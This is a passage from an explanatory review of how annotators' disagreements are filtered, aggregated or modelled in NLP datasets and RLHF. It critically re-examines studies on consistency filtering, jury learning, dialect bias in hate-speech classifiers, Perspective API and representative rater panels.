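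Classifying an inconsistent answer takes more judgement. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. They relied heavily on whether they themselves could imagine a stable preference about the content. Requesters who do the same may dismiss unusual opinions that people really hold. Consistency checks also miss people who interpret the question differently from others but always in the same way. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

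Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects majority verdicts in PluriHarms. Language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much among requests on one theme as among requests in general. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

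Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms when the panel was drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when it was drawn only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts together. Removing the less consistent half would by itself have changed about 11% of verdicts.

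The filter also favours strict annotators. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable answers lean towards leniency. But the ratio also penalises people who distinguish between mild and serious requests on the same theme. Someone who gives 5 to a question about finding an old friend's address and 95 to one about tracking an ex-partner would count as inconsistent on privacy, while someone who gives both 90 would not. The filter may therefore remove some lenient annotators who read carefully. Demographic characteristics hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group in particular, but it could still remove a point of view. The researchers acknowledge that filtering may discard valid answers and leave open whether it improves the trained model.

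Methods that compare annotators with each other carry a greater risk, because they can give someone who consistently holds an unpopular view the same low weight as someone who makes mistakes. Dawid and Skene's widely copied 1979 method assumes that each item has one true label. It alternates between estimating those labels and estimating how often each annotator departs from them, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, until the results settle. Xu and Jurgens point out that such models treat disagreement as unreliability.

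Repeating items is safer because it compares each person's labels with their own earlier ones, but it takes a lot of labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so everyone must label several hundred items. Even then, someone who is consistent 75% of the time could easily score from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats. In Kumar's toxicity data, most people labelled only about 20 comments in total.

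Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could shift a whole workforce's judgements in the same direction. Averaging more labels would not remove such a shift. They propose ways to test for it but have not yet measured it.

### What a majority vote discards

Majority vote can discard a view even if every label is sincere and careful. Suppose a fifth of the annotators in a pool belong to a group whose members each have a probability of 0.8 of calling a certain comment offensive. For everyone else, the probability is 0.2. An annotator picked at random then answers "offensive" with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The probability that at least three out of five do so is:

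10 × 0.32³ × 0.68² + 5 × 0.32⁴ × 0.68 + 0.32⁵ ≈ 0.19

The same calculation for other panels gives these results.

| Panel | Chance that the majority answers "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Five people from the smaller group | 94% |
| Five people from the larger group | 6% |
| Five people picked at random from the pool | 19% |
| One person from the smaller group and four from the larger | 15% |
| 25 people picked at random from the pool | 3% |

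A requester who reserves one seat in five for the smaller group, to be fair, makes that group's view slightly less likely to be chosen as the gold label, because this rules out panels that happen to include two or more of its members. Recruiting more people at random makes the gold label a more reliable record of what most of the pool thinks, which almost eliminates the smaller group's view.

The groups in this example differ much more in their labels than most demographic groups do. Group membership would explain about 26% of the variance in the labels, compared with at most 6.2% for any characteristic that Wang's team measured. The groups are more like people who share a strong opinion on the subject than people who share an age band or a level of education.

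Real annotator pools may also be less balanced than this one. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* notes that requesters often set no limit on how much one person can label, so a few workers can dominate a dataset. In the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, 18 people supplied all 86,529 labels.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured whose labels majority vote discards. For eight tasks in three datasets, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same items. Of the 82 annotators who labeled Reddit comments for disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 annotators who rated whether texts were positive or negative also had very low agreement with the majority.

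These figures show that gold labels match some annotators much better than others, but they don't explain why. Disgust is rare in the data, so an annotator's kappa may depend on a handful of comments, and some annotators labelled very few comments overall. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that careless labelling can also produce low agreement.

They then compared groups of annotators in the dataset of positive and negative texts. White annotators' agreement with the majority averaged a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators, while differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so agreement with the majority varies far more within each group than between them. The gap is less certain than the published p-value of 0.03 suggests. The test appears to include about 2,390 annotators, but the dataset has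 only 1,481, so some may have been counted more than once. With 1,481, a gap of this size might not be significant.

### Releasing the votes

The simplest alternative to a gold label is to let dataset users decide how to combine the votes. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which a requester can release annotations. The table shows each level for the tweet about Fox News, which two of five annotators called offensive.

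| What the requester releases | What a user can learn |
|---|---|
| Gold label | The label is "not offensive" |
| Vote shares | The annotators split three to two |
| Each person's labels, under an anonymous number | Whether the same two people also dissented on other tweets |
| Each person's labels and background | Whether the two dissenters have anything recorded in common |

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual annotators' labels, preferably anonymously, and including the annotators' backgrounds where the requester can do so responsibly. The main difficulty is privacy, since an unusual profile can identify an annotator. A requester who can't release backgrounds can still analyse how disagreement relates to annotators' demographics and share the findings with users, as Díaz and colleagues suggest.

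Vote shares are enough to train a model on the distribution of labels. In ordinary training, the model receives a penalty for each item, usually calculated as

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to "offensive" and q is the target. The gold label sets q to 0 for the Fox News tweet, which pushes p towards 0. A distribution, also called a soft label, sets q to 0.4. The loss is then lowest when p is also 0.4, so training pushes the model's output to reflect people's disagreement about the tweet.

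Training a model on annotators' disagreement may help even on tasks with checkable answers. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study in which a model got better at marking parts of speech when it also learned to predict the spread of annotators' answers.

But a distribution based on five votes is only a rough estimate, and it doesn't show who disagrees. In the worked example, a perfect model would predict that 32% of people find the comment offensive, and it would predict the same for a comment that 32% of each group finds offensive. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone who has to act on a prediction often needs to know who objects and why, as well as how many.

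### Predicting each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. The model uses the same layers to turn a text into numbers for every annotator, but it has a separate final layer for each one, which learns only from the items that person labelled. It predicts how each annotator would label a new text, and can then combine the predictions by majority vote or in some other way. The training data must therefore link each label to a person, though it doesn't need to include anyone's background.

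They tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, where annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. The table shows how well three models predicted the majority label. Precision is the share of a model's flagged posts that the majority had called hateful, and recall is the share of the hateful posts that the model flagged.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
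| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 49.5% | 68.8% | 21 minutes |
| Shared layers, one final layer per annotator | 59.5 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 22 minutes |
| A completely separate model per annotator | 53.5 | 64.0% | 46.1% | 158 minutes |

The model with shared layers predicted majority labels better than the model trained on them. The researchers suggest that this is because majority labels can contradict each other. About three people labelled each post, so two posts with the same insult may have different majority labels because different people voted on them. Each person's own labels may be more consistent and so easier to learn. The model with shared layers raised fewer false alarms but missed 40% of the hateful posts, compared with 31% for the model trained on majority labels. A platform whose priority is catching hate speech might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

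The predictions also show where people are likely to disagree. The spread of the predicted votes matched real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did, and it was more than three times as large when the model's majority prediction was wrong. A platform could use this spread to send doubtful posts to human moderators.

The method works less well when each annotator has labelled few items. On the emotion data, with 82 annotators, it beat ordinary training for only two of six emotions. Some annotators had no examples of a particular emotion in the training data, so their final layers had nothing to learn from. When only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each were included, it did better on four of the six, though most of the differences were within the variation between training runs. In many crowdsourced datasets, no annotator labels close to 1,000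 items.

A common solution is to build a model that starts from what annotators have in common and learns how each person differs. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling and conclude that the most successful models use it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This outperformed both majority-vote training and a separate model for every annotator, and it required less computation than the separate models. Grouping by agreement avoids assuming that people of the same age or race think alike, but it still places people whose views nobody else shares in a group with others.

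### Choosing a panel

If a model predicts 18 annotators and then takes their majority vote, the same people still win. Gordon and colleagues therefore ask whoever uses the model to decide openly whose judgements should count. Their method, jury learning, works as follows:

1. The user fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying characteristics such as "woman" or "conservative".
2. The model predicts how every suitable annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment, using the text, the person's earlier labels and their recorded groups.
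3. The system draws many juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. The verdict is the median of these averages. The system also reports how many of the juries would have decided otherwise.

The dataset must include each annotator's labels and every characteristic by which the user might want to choose annotators. Gordon and colleagues used Kumar's data, in which annotators rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The table shows the average error in predicting individual annotators' ratings of new comments.

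| Model | All annotators | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction for everyone | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Jury learning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The ordinary model was much worse at predicting Black annotators' labels than other annotators' labels, and jury learning nearly closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from modelling individual annotators. A version given only their groups had an error of 0.81. This fits Orlikowski's finding that a person's earlier labels are more useful than their demographic profile. Because the method models individuals, its jurors are particular people from the dataset, and the results don't show how well it would predict the labels of someone who had never labelled anything.

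Rare combinations of traits are also a problem. The test data had only 54 conservative Hispanic men, for example. Gordon and colleagues warn that when the model has little data on a group, it may rely too much on data from other people and misrepresent those the user wanted to include. The system doesn't fill a jury if there are too few suitable annotators, but its predictions for the juries it does fill may still be inaccurate.

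Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, what juries they would choose, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as large as among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large. The juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments. The researchers attribute this to the more diverse juries, but the comparison also changed the model, so some verdicts might have changed even if the juries had matched the original annotators. Comparing two juries within the same model would separate the effects.

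Jury learning also makes it easier to see how much extra weight a minority needs to change a verdict. In the worked example, "offensive" becomes the likelier verdict of a twelve-person jury only when the smaller group has at least seven seats. That group is a fifth of the pool, so whoever chooses the jury would have to explain why it should have a majority. There may be a good reason, such as the comment attacking that group, but the model doesn't provide one. A user could also choose jurors to get a verdict they already wanted.

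### Whose answers do these models get wrong?

A model that predicts each annotator's labels individually may still predict dissenters' labels poorly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they compared the algorithms' errors with how often others disagreed with that person about the same texts.

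The algorithms' predictions were less accurate for people who disagreed more. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the scale's squared range. On a 100-point scale, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25. The pattern remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

They conclude that current methods are biased towards people with popular opinions. However, careless annotators also disagree with others often and are hard to predict. The researchers assumed that the datasets' labels reflected what people thought, so their results combine poor modelling of unpopular views with noise. Having annotators label some items twice would help separate the two, because a model should be able to learn the views of a dissenter who gives the same answer both times.

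The algorithms were not significantly better at predicting the labels of people who had labelled more items. This seems to conflict with the results on the emotion data, where removing people with few labels helped. One possible explanation is that many of the algorithms rely mainly on what annotators have in common, so extra labels from one person make little difference. The study also compared different people instead of removing labels from the same person, and people who label a lot may differ in other ways that affect how predictable they are.

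Researchers often don't test the qualities that would matter to users. Khurana and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 64 papers and found little work on whether models can distinguish unclear texts from texts that are clear but divide people, or whether they present disagreement in a way that users can understand. Xu and Jurgens add that in most evaluations of fairness, researchers report gaps between groups without defining what result would be fair.

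### The case for one label

A platform has to make a single decision about whether to remove a post, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike. Although majority vote hid the smaller group's view in the earlier example, it is a good way to correct mistakes when annotators apply a written rule, as in prescriptive annotation. If each annotator applies the rule correctly 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five will be right 97% of the time.

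A single label is also cheaper and easier to check. Perspectivist models need more detailed data and more computing power, and they make it harder to decide which annotators to filter out. Sometimes they add nothing; Khurana and colleagues accept, for example, that one combined label is enough for severe hate speech that everyone recognises.

Perspectivists can reply that a platform can make one decision about a post even if the dataset keeps several labels for it. Using the same jury and threshold for every post would be as uniform as using gold labels, and the platform could later change the jury or the threshold without paying for new labels. This reply is less convincing if the jury changes with the topic, as Gordon and colleagues allow, because the platform then has to decide each post's topic, and similar posts may go to different juries.

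Many datasets were labeled without a detailed rule. Röttger and colleagues argue that if the requester asked for personal opinions, reducing them to a single label defeats the purpose of collecting them.

The case for a single label is therefore strong when annotators apply a detailed rule and weak when they give their own opinions. It is mainly about how to use the labels, so it gives requesters little reason to discard the individual votes. If they keep only the gold label, they can't recover the votes it was calculated from.

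## Do annotators' views carry over into trained models?

A model trained on people's labels can pick up their views. Its behaviour also depends on the texts the requester chose, the training method and any rules the developers wrote. Researchers can attribute a model's behaviour to its annotators only if they keep these other influences constant, and few studies fully manage this.

### African American English and hate speech classifiers

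The early evidence comes from classifiers that flag offensive tweets. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, one of 25,000 published by Davidson's team in 2017 and one of 100,000 from 2018. They used software to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that it was in African American English. The higher this probability, the more often annotators had labeled the tweet "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35).

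The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes on African American English with those on the English that the software associates with white users.

| Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 data: flagged as offensive, but annotators had not called it offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 data: flagged as abusive, but annotators had not called it abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
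| 2017 data: passed as harmless, but annotators had objected to it | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 data: passed as harmless, but annotators had objected to it | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first two rows count tweets that the annotators had not labeled offensive or abusive, so the classifiers exaggerated whatever bias the labels contained. The choice of tweets probably contributed. Davidson's team had collected theirs by searching Twitter for about 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. The classifier was wrong about only 5.7% of the tweets in African American English overall, which is possible only if annotators had labeled at least 88% of them offensive. The training data therefore contained few harmless examples of the dialect, so the classifier could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness.

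*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that this could happen even if every label were correct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a similar problem with words for identities, which can become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. Adding ordinary tweets in the dialect might therefore help even if the annotators stayed the same.

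Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. All the classifiers tended to flag African American English more often than standard American English.

To test whether annotation also contributed, Sap's team had people on Mechanical Turk label 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, while others also saw either its likely dialect or instructions to consider the author's likely race. Different people worked in each condition, and five of them labelled each tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

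| What annotators saw | Offensive to you? | Could be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The tweet and a prompt about the author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The dialect information did not significantly affect whether annotators were offended themselves, but the other changes were significant. Because the tweets were the same, some of the bias must come from annotation, and that bias depended partly on what the requester told annotators, not only on their fixed views. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

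They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much less biased the classifiers would be if annotators had better instructions. Recruiting more Black annotators might not have had the same effect, since the later studies by Sap's group found no difference in how Black and white annotators judged the dialect.

### Whose judgements did Perspective API match?

Perspective API, a service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues also tested whose judgements these scores matched. They grouped the annotators of the 571 posts in their second study by identity or attitude, then correlated each group's racism ratings with Perspective's scores.

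For anti-Black posts, the correlation between the scores and annotators' ratings was 0.29 for annotators with above-average racist beliefs and 0.17 for the rest (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, the correlation was 0.22 higher for women than for men, and 0.14 higher for people who believe in one "correct" English than for people who don't. The gap between white and Black annotators was 0.08 and not quite significant.

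The researchers infer from correlations that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators with racist beliefs do. But a correlation can't show this, because it measures only how two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one group rated every post a point higher, its correlation with Perspective would stay the same. People with few racist beliefs may also have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, and ratings that vary so little can't correlate strongly with Perspective's scores even if both are high. The researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

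Jigsaw's Perspective API flags African American English as toxic too often, but nobody outside Jigsaw can tell whether this comes from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. The instructions also differed from Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. Under that definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

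Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close after December 31. Its influence will last longer because developers have used it to build language models. In 29 of the papers that Hartmann's team reviewed, researchers used Perspective to remove text it rated toxic from training data, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. The judgements of Perspective's annotators can therefore affect a chatbot that never trained on their labels. If developers use Perspective both to filter the data and to test the model, the test won't show what the filter wrongly removed.

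### Comparing a dataset with groups around the world

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, developed a way to measure whose judgements a dataset or model matches, even when the annotators are unknown. They put samples of existing datasets on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves, and collected 16,299 annotations from 1,096 people in 87 countries.

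In one task, 612 people judged how acceptable 300 actions were, such as "telling a woman what to do". The actions came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of judgements about social norms. In the other task, 484 people judged whether 300 texts from the Dynahate dataset were hate speech. For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the ratings of every item and correlated these averages with the dataset's labels and with the predictions of several models.

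Social Chemistry's labels correlated at 0.76 with ratings by people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, and at 0.54 with ratings by people from African-Islamic countries. The researchers conclude that the datasets and models best match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

However, the groups differed greatly in size. English speakers' countries supplied 8,289 ratings of the Social Chemistry items, or about 28 per item. African-Islamic countries supplied 316, about one per item, probably from fewer than 20 people. As in Pei and Jurgens's comparison of racial groups, noise in the smaller group's averages lowers its correlation even if the dataset matches both groups equally well:

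expected correlation = true correlation × √reliability

reliability = α / (α + (1 − α)/n)

Here α is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement within the group, and n is the number of people who rated each item. The last column shows the expected correlation if Social Chemistry matched every group as well as it matches people from English-speaking countries. The calculation assumes that each group's ratings were spread randomly over the 300 items and leaves out items that nobody in the group rated.

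| Group | Ratings | α | Published correlation | Expected if all groups matched equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
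| Black | 465 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Noise alone could explain almost all of these gaps. For African-Islamic and Confucian countries, the published figures are well above the expected ones, perhaps because α is a rough estimate in small groups. But even if people from African-Islamic countries agreed with each other as much as people from English-speaking countries did, the expected correlation would be only 0.59. With so few ratings, the difference between 0.59 and 0.54 could easily be chance.

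Santy and colleagues also argue that datasets match the people who annotated them. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely in their thirties, but its labels correlated more strongly with ratings from volunteers in their twenties (0.74) than with ratings from those in their thirties (0.66). Noise could explain this gap. The volunteers in their twenties supplied nearly five times as many ratings, and the noise from having fewer ratings would lower the older group's correlation to about 0.65.

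The gap between native and non-native English speakers is harder to explain this way. Non-native speakers supplied 2,157 ratings of Social Chemistry items, enough for an expected correlation of about 0.69, but the published figure is 0.62. On hate speech, the expected correlation is 0.52 and the published one is 0.46. Each shortfall could be due to chance, but both correlations are lower than expected. Non-native speakers may have different views from the original annotators, or they may sometimes have understood the English differently.

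These calculations show that Social Chemistry's correlations with small groups are too noisy to establish whether it represents everyone equally well. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by repeatedly drawing equally small samples from the large groups, as Lee's team did with random groups of five annotators.

### What one reward function does with two groups

Chatbot developers use people's judgements in a different way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Developers use these preference data to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

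P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer A and the other 30% always prefer B. The best-fitting reward difference between A and B is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which gives a 70% probability of preferring A. The same difference would fit if there were no groups and every annotator chose A 70% of the time. The reward function therefore reflects the size of the majority but not whether the annotators are split into two groups that disagree.

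Training can then turn this majority into near unanimity. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

P(A) / P(B) = original ratio × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model would give them as follows.

| β | Answer A | Answer B |
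|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

With a weak penalty, the chatbot almost never gives the minority's answer, although nearly a third of annotators preferred it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its ideal result is the same, though actual training may stop well short of it.

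A compromise answer would not necessarily do better. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three answers A, C, B and the other 30% rank them B, C, A, so that C is everyone's second choice. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.58 for A, 0 for C and −0.58 for B. At a β of 0.1, the ideal model would give A about 300 times as often as C.

Most demographic groups differ much less than these two, so replacing one with another would usually change the preference data less. But the same process can turn a small majority among annotators into a large one in the model's answers. If 55% of annotators prefer A, the ideal model at a β of 0.1 gives A 88% of the time.

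### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany on Prolific, and each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, scoring qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. To compare women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black participants, the researchers used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, keeping the number of ratings equal within each comparison. They repeated this with seven language models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results.

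Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

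Technical choices had larger effects on toxicity, as the next table shows.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 points |
| A five-point rating scale instead of a yes/no scale | 4.4 points |
| Every individual rating instead of the majority vote | 8.4 points |
| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | 13.9 points |

The effect of the annotators' background may be even less certain than these figures suggest. The seven models in each comparison all learned from the same two sets of ratings, so similar results across models don't show that other women and men would produce the same difference. Participants also rated different answers from a pool of 1,761, so the two sets contained partly different texts. Training on two random halves of the participants would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

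The emotional awareness results also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standards. Conservative and Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had. The conservative and Black participants may have been more lenient or valued something that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't reflect. The researchers found 85% agreement between these scores and those of human experts, but the experts' standards may also be closer to one group's than another's.

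Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 22.9 for averaging the ratings and 15.8 for majority vote. They attribute the advantage of keeping every rating to the information in people's disagreement, but averaging hides that disagreement and worked nearly as well. An average still reflects how strongly people objected, which may matter more than keeping their individual answers.

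Some of a model's values come from the base model it was built on, rather than from its annotators or the training method. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained from different base models, including Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The reward models still differed systematically in their values, and the researchers traced these differences to the base models. Two developers who hire the same annotators may therefore end up with chatbots that favour different answers.

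### Making the raters resemble the public

PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri's team checked for inconsistency, is unusual because it links people's preferences to their backgrounds. Kirk and colleagues released it in 2024. Participants in several countries talked with language models and scored alternative answers at each turn.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM to test whether a group of raters that resembles the US population produces a different model. They chose raters by a lottery method used for citizens' assemblies, which draws people at random while meeting quotas. Their quotas covered age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 of PRISM's 1,394 raters with usable data.

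They trained four versions of Llama. The first used only the panel's preferences. The second used every rater's preferences, weighted by the rater's chance of being drawn. The third used every rater's preferences without weights, and the fourth used those of a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had chosen to represent the US.

The researchers compared the models using 75 principles for chatbot behaviour that about 1,000 US adults helped write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers five times per question. A model's score in the table is how many of the other four models it beat, on average.

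| Training data | Pairs of answers | Approximate passes through the data | Score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| All raters | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| All raters, weighted | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US subset | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Panel of 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

The model trained on all raters lost to the panel's model in 61.8% of direct comparisons and to the weighted model in 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters move a model towards the public's values.

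The weighted result probably shows the effect of representation better. The researchers prove that weighting is equivalent to averaging the training objective over every panel the lottery could draw. If representation were the main cause, the weighted model should therefore do about as well as a typical panel's model. Its advantage was much smaller than that of the panel's model, so something else probably helped the panel's model.

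Repetition may explain the differences in scores. Every model received the same number of training updates, so those with less data saw it more often, and the scores rise with the number of passes over the data. The researchers reduced the number of updates for the two smaller datasets and found the same order, but these models still saw their data several times as often as the others. None of the five models was trained on data from 145 randomly chosen raters, which would have separated the effect of representation from the effects of a small dataset.

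Even the two-point advantage of the weighted model may not come from demographics. The weighting also fixed each rater's total influence, whereas in the unweighted version raters who made more comparisons counted for more. Although the panel matched US demographic quotas, only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and a British rater can fill a quota for age or religion without sharing American views. Developers can therefore learn little from the experiment about how much a representative American panel would change a chatbot.

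### What developers want from annotators

Whether a chatbot's annotators should resemble the public depends on why the developers consult them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that the developers should follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if the developers disagree.

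| Role | Who should be recruited | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As error, usually settled by the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | As part of the answer, recorded in percentages |
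| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | By a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, fits the first role. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they preferred applicants who agreed with their own labels at least 75% of the time. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, they also said that their labellers did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by the models. Under the extension model this is not a defect, since the labellers were there to represent OpenAI, but it matters a great deal if people later describe the result as aligned with "human" values.

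In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. DeepMind's researchers asked annotators that year whether answers broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice. Coyne classifies the annotators' judgements in both projects as evidence, although annotators who apply a company's rules could also be seen as extending its judgement.

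These accounts are four years old and reveal little about who trains the leading chatbots of 2026. Developers can also rely less on annotators for values. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model uses them to compare answers. This gives the developers more influence, just as prescriptive annotation gives more influence to the people who write its detailed guidelines. However, the model's interpretation of the principles still depends on its training data.

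Coyne warns that developers often mix the roles in ways that make them undermine each other. For example, they may want to know what a community finds offensive but dismiss annotators who disagree with them. Vague instructions create a similar problem. When developers tell annotators only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some may apply what they take to be company policy and others their own values. Developers might also present their decisions as the public's while keeping control of the outcome, which could make them seem less responsible for harm.

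The right way to interpret the 70/30 example also depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement and the designers prefer A, the 30% are wrong. If the question is whether a dose of medicine is safe, developers should find out which group knows more about medicine. If the question is what the community finds offensive, the 70/30 split is the answer, and a model that gives A 99.98% of the time misrepresents the community's views. Annotators with authority may decide by majority vote, but only if the developers chose them fairly and agreed to accept the result.

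Authority is the hardest role to establish. Coyne requires annotators to be a random or representative group and says developers must probably also consent to be bound by them. Yet one of the paper's two main examples is jury learning, in which the model's user picks the jury. By Coyne's standard, such a jury has little authority of its own, because the user could have picked another.

Coyne recommends using different annotators for different questions. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone, experts could check medical facts, a sample of the community could judge offensiveness, and a representative panel could decide how to handle political controversies. But many answers raise several of these questions at once. For example, a reply about vaccination may involve medical facts, politics and tone. Someone must then decide how much each group's judgement counts, and developers will be making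 that decision themselves unless they give it to a panel as well.

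## Can a language model stand in for annotators of a given group?

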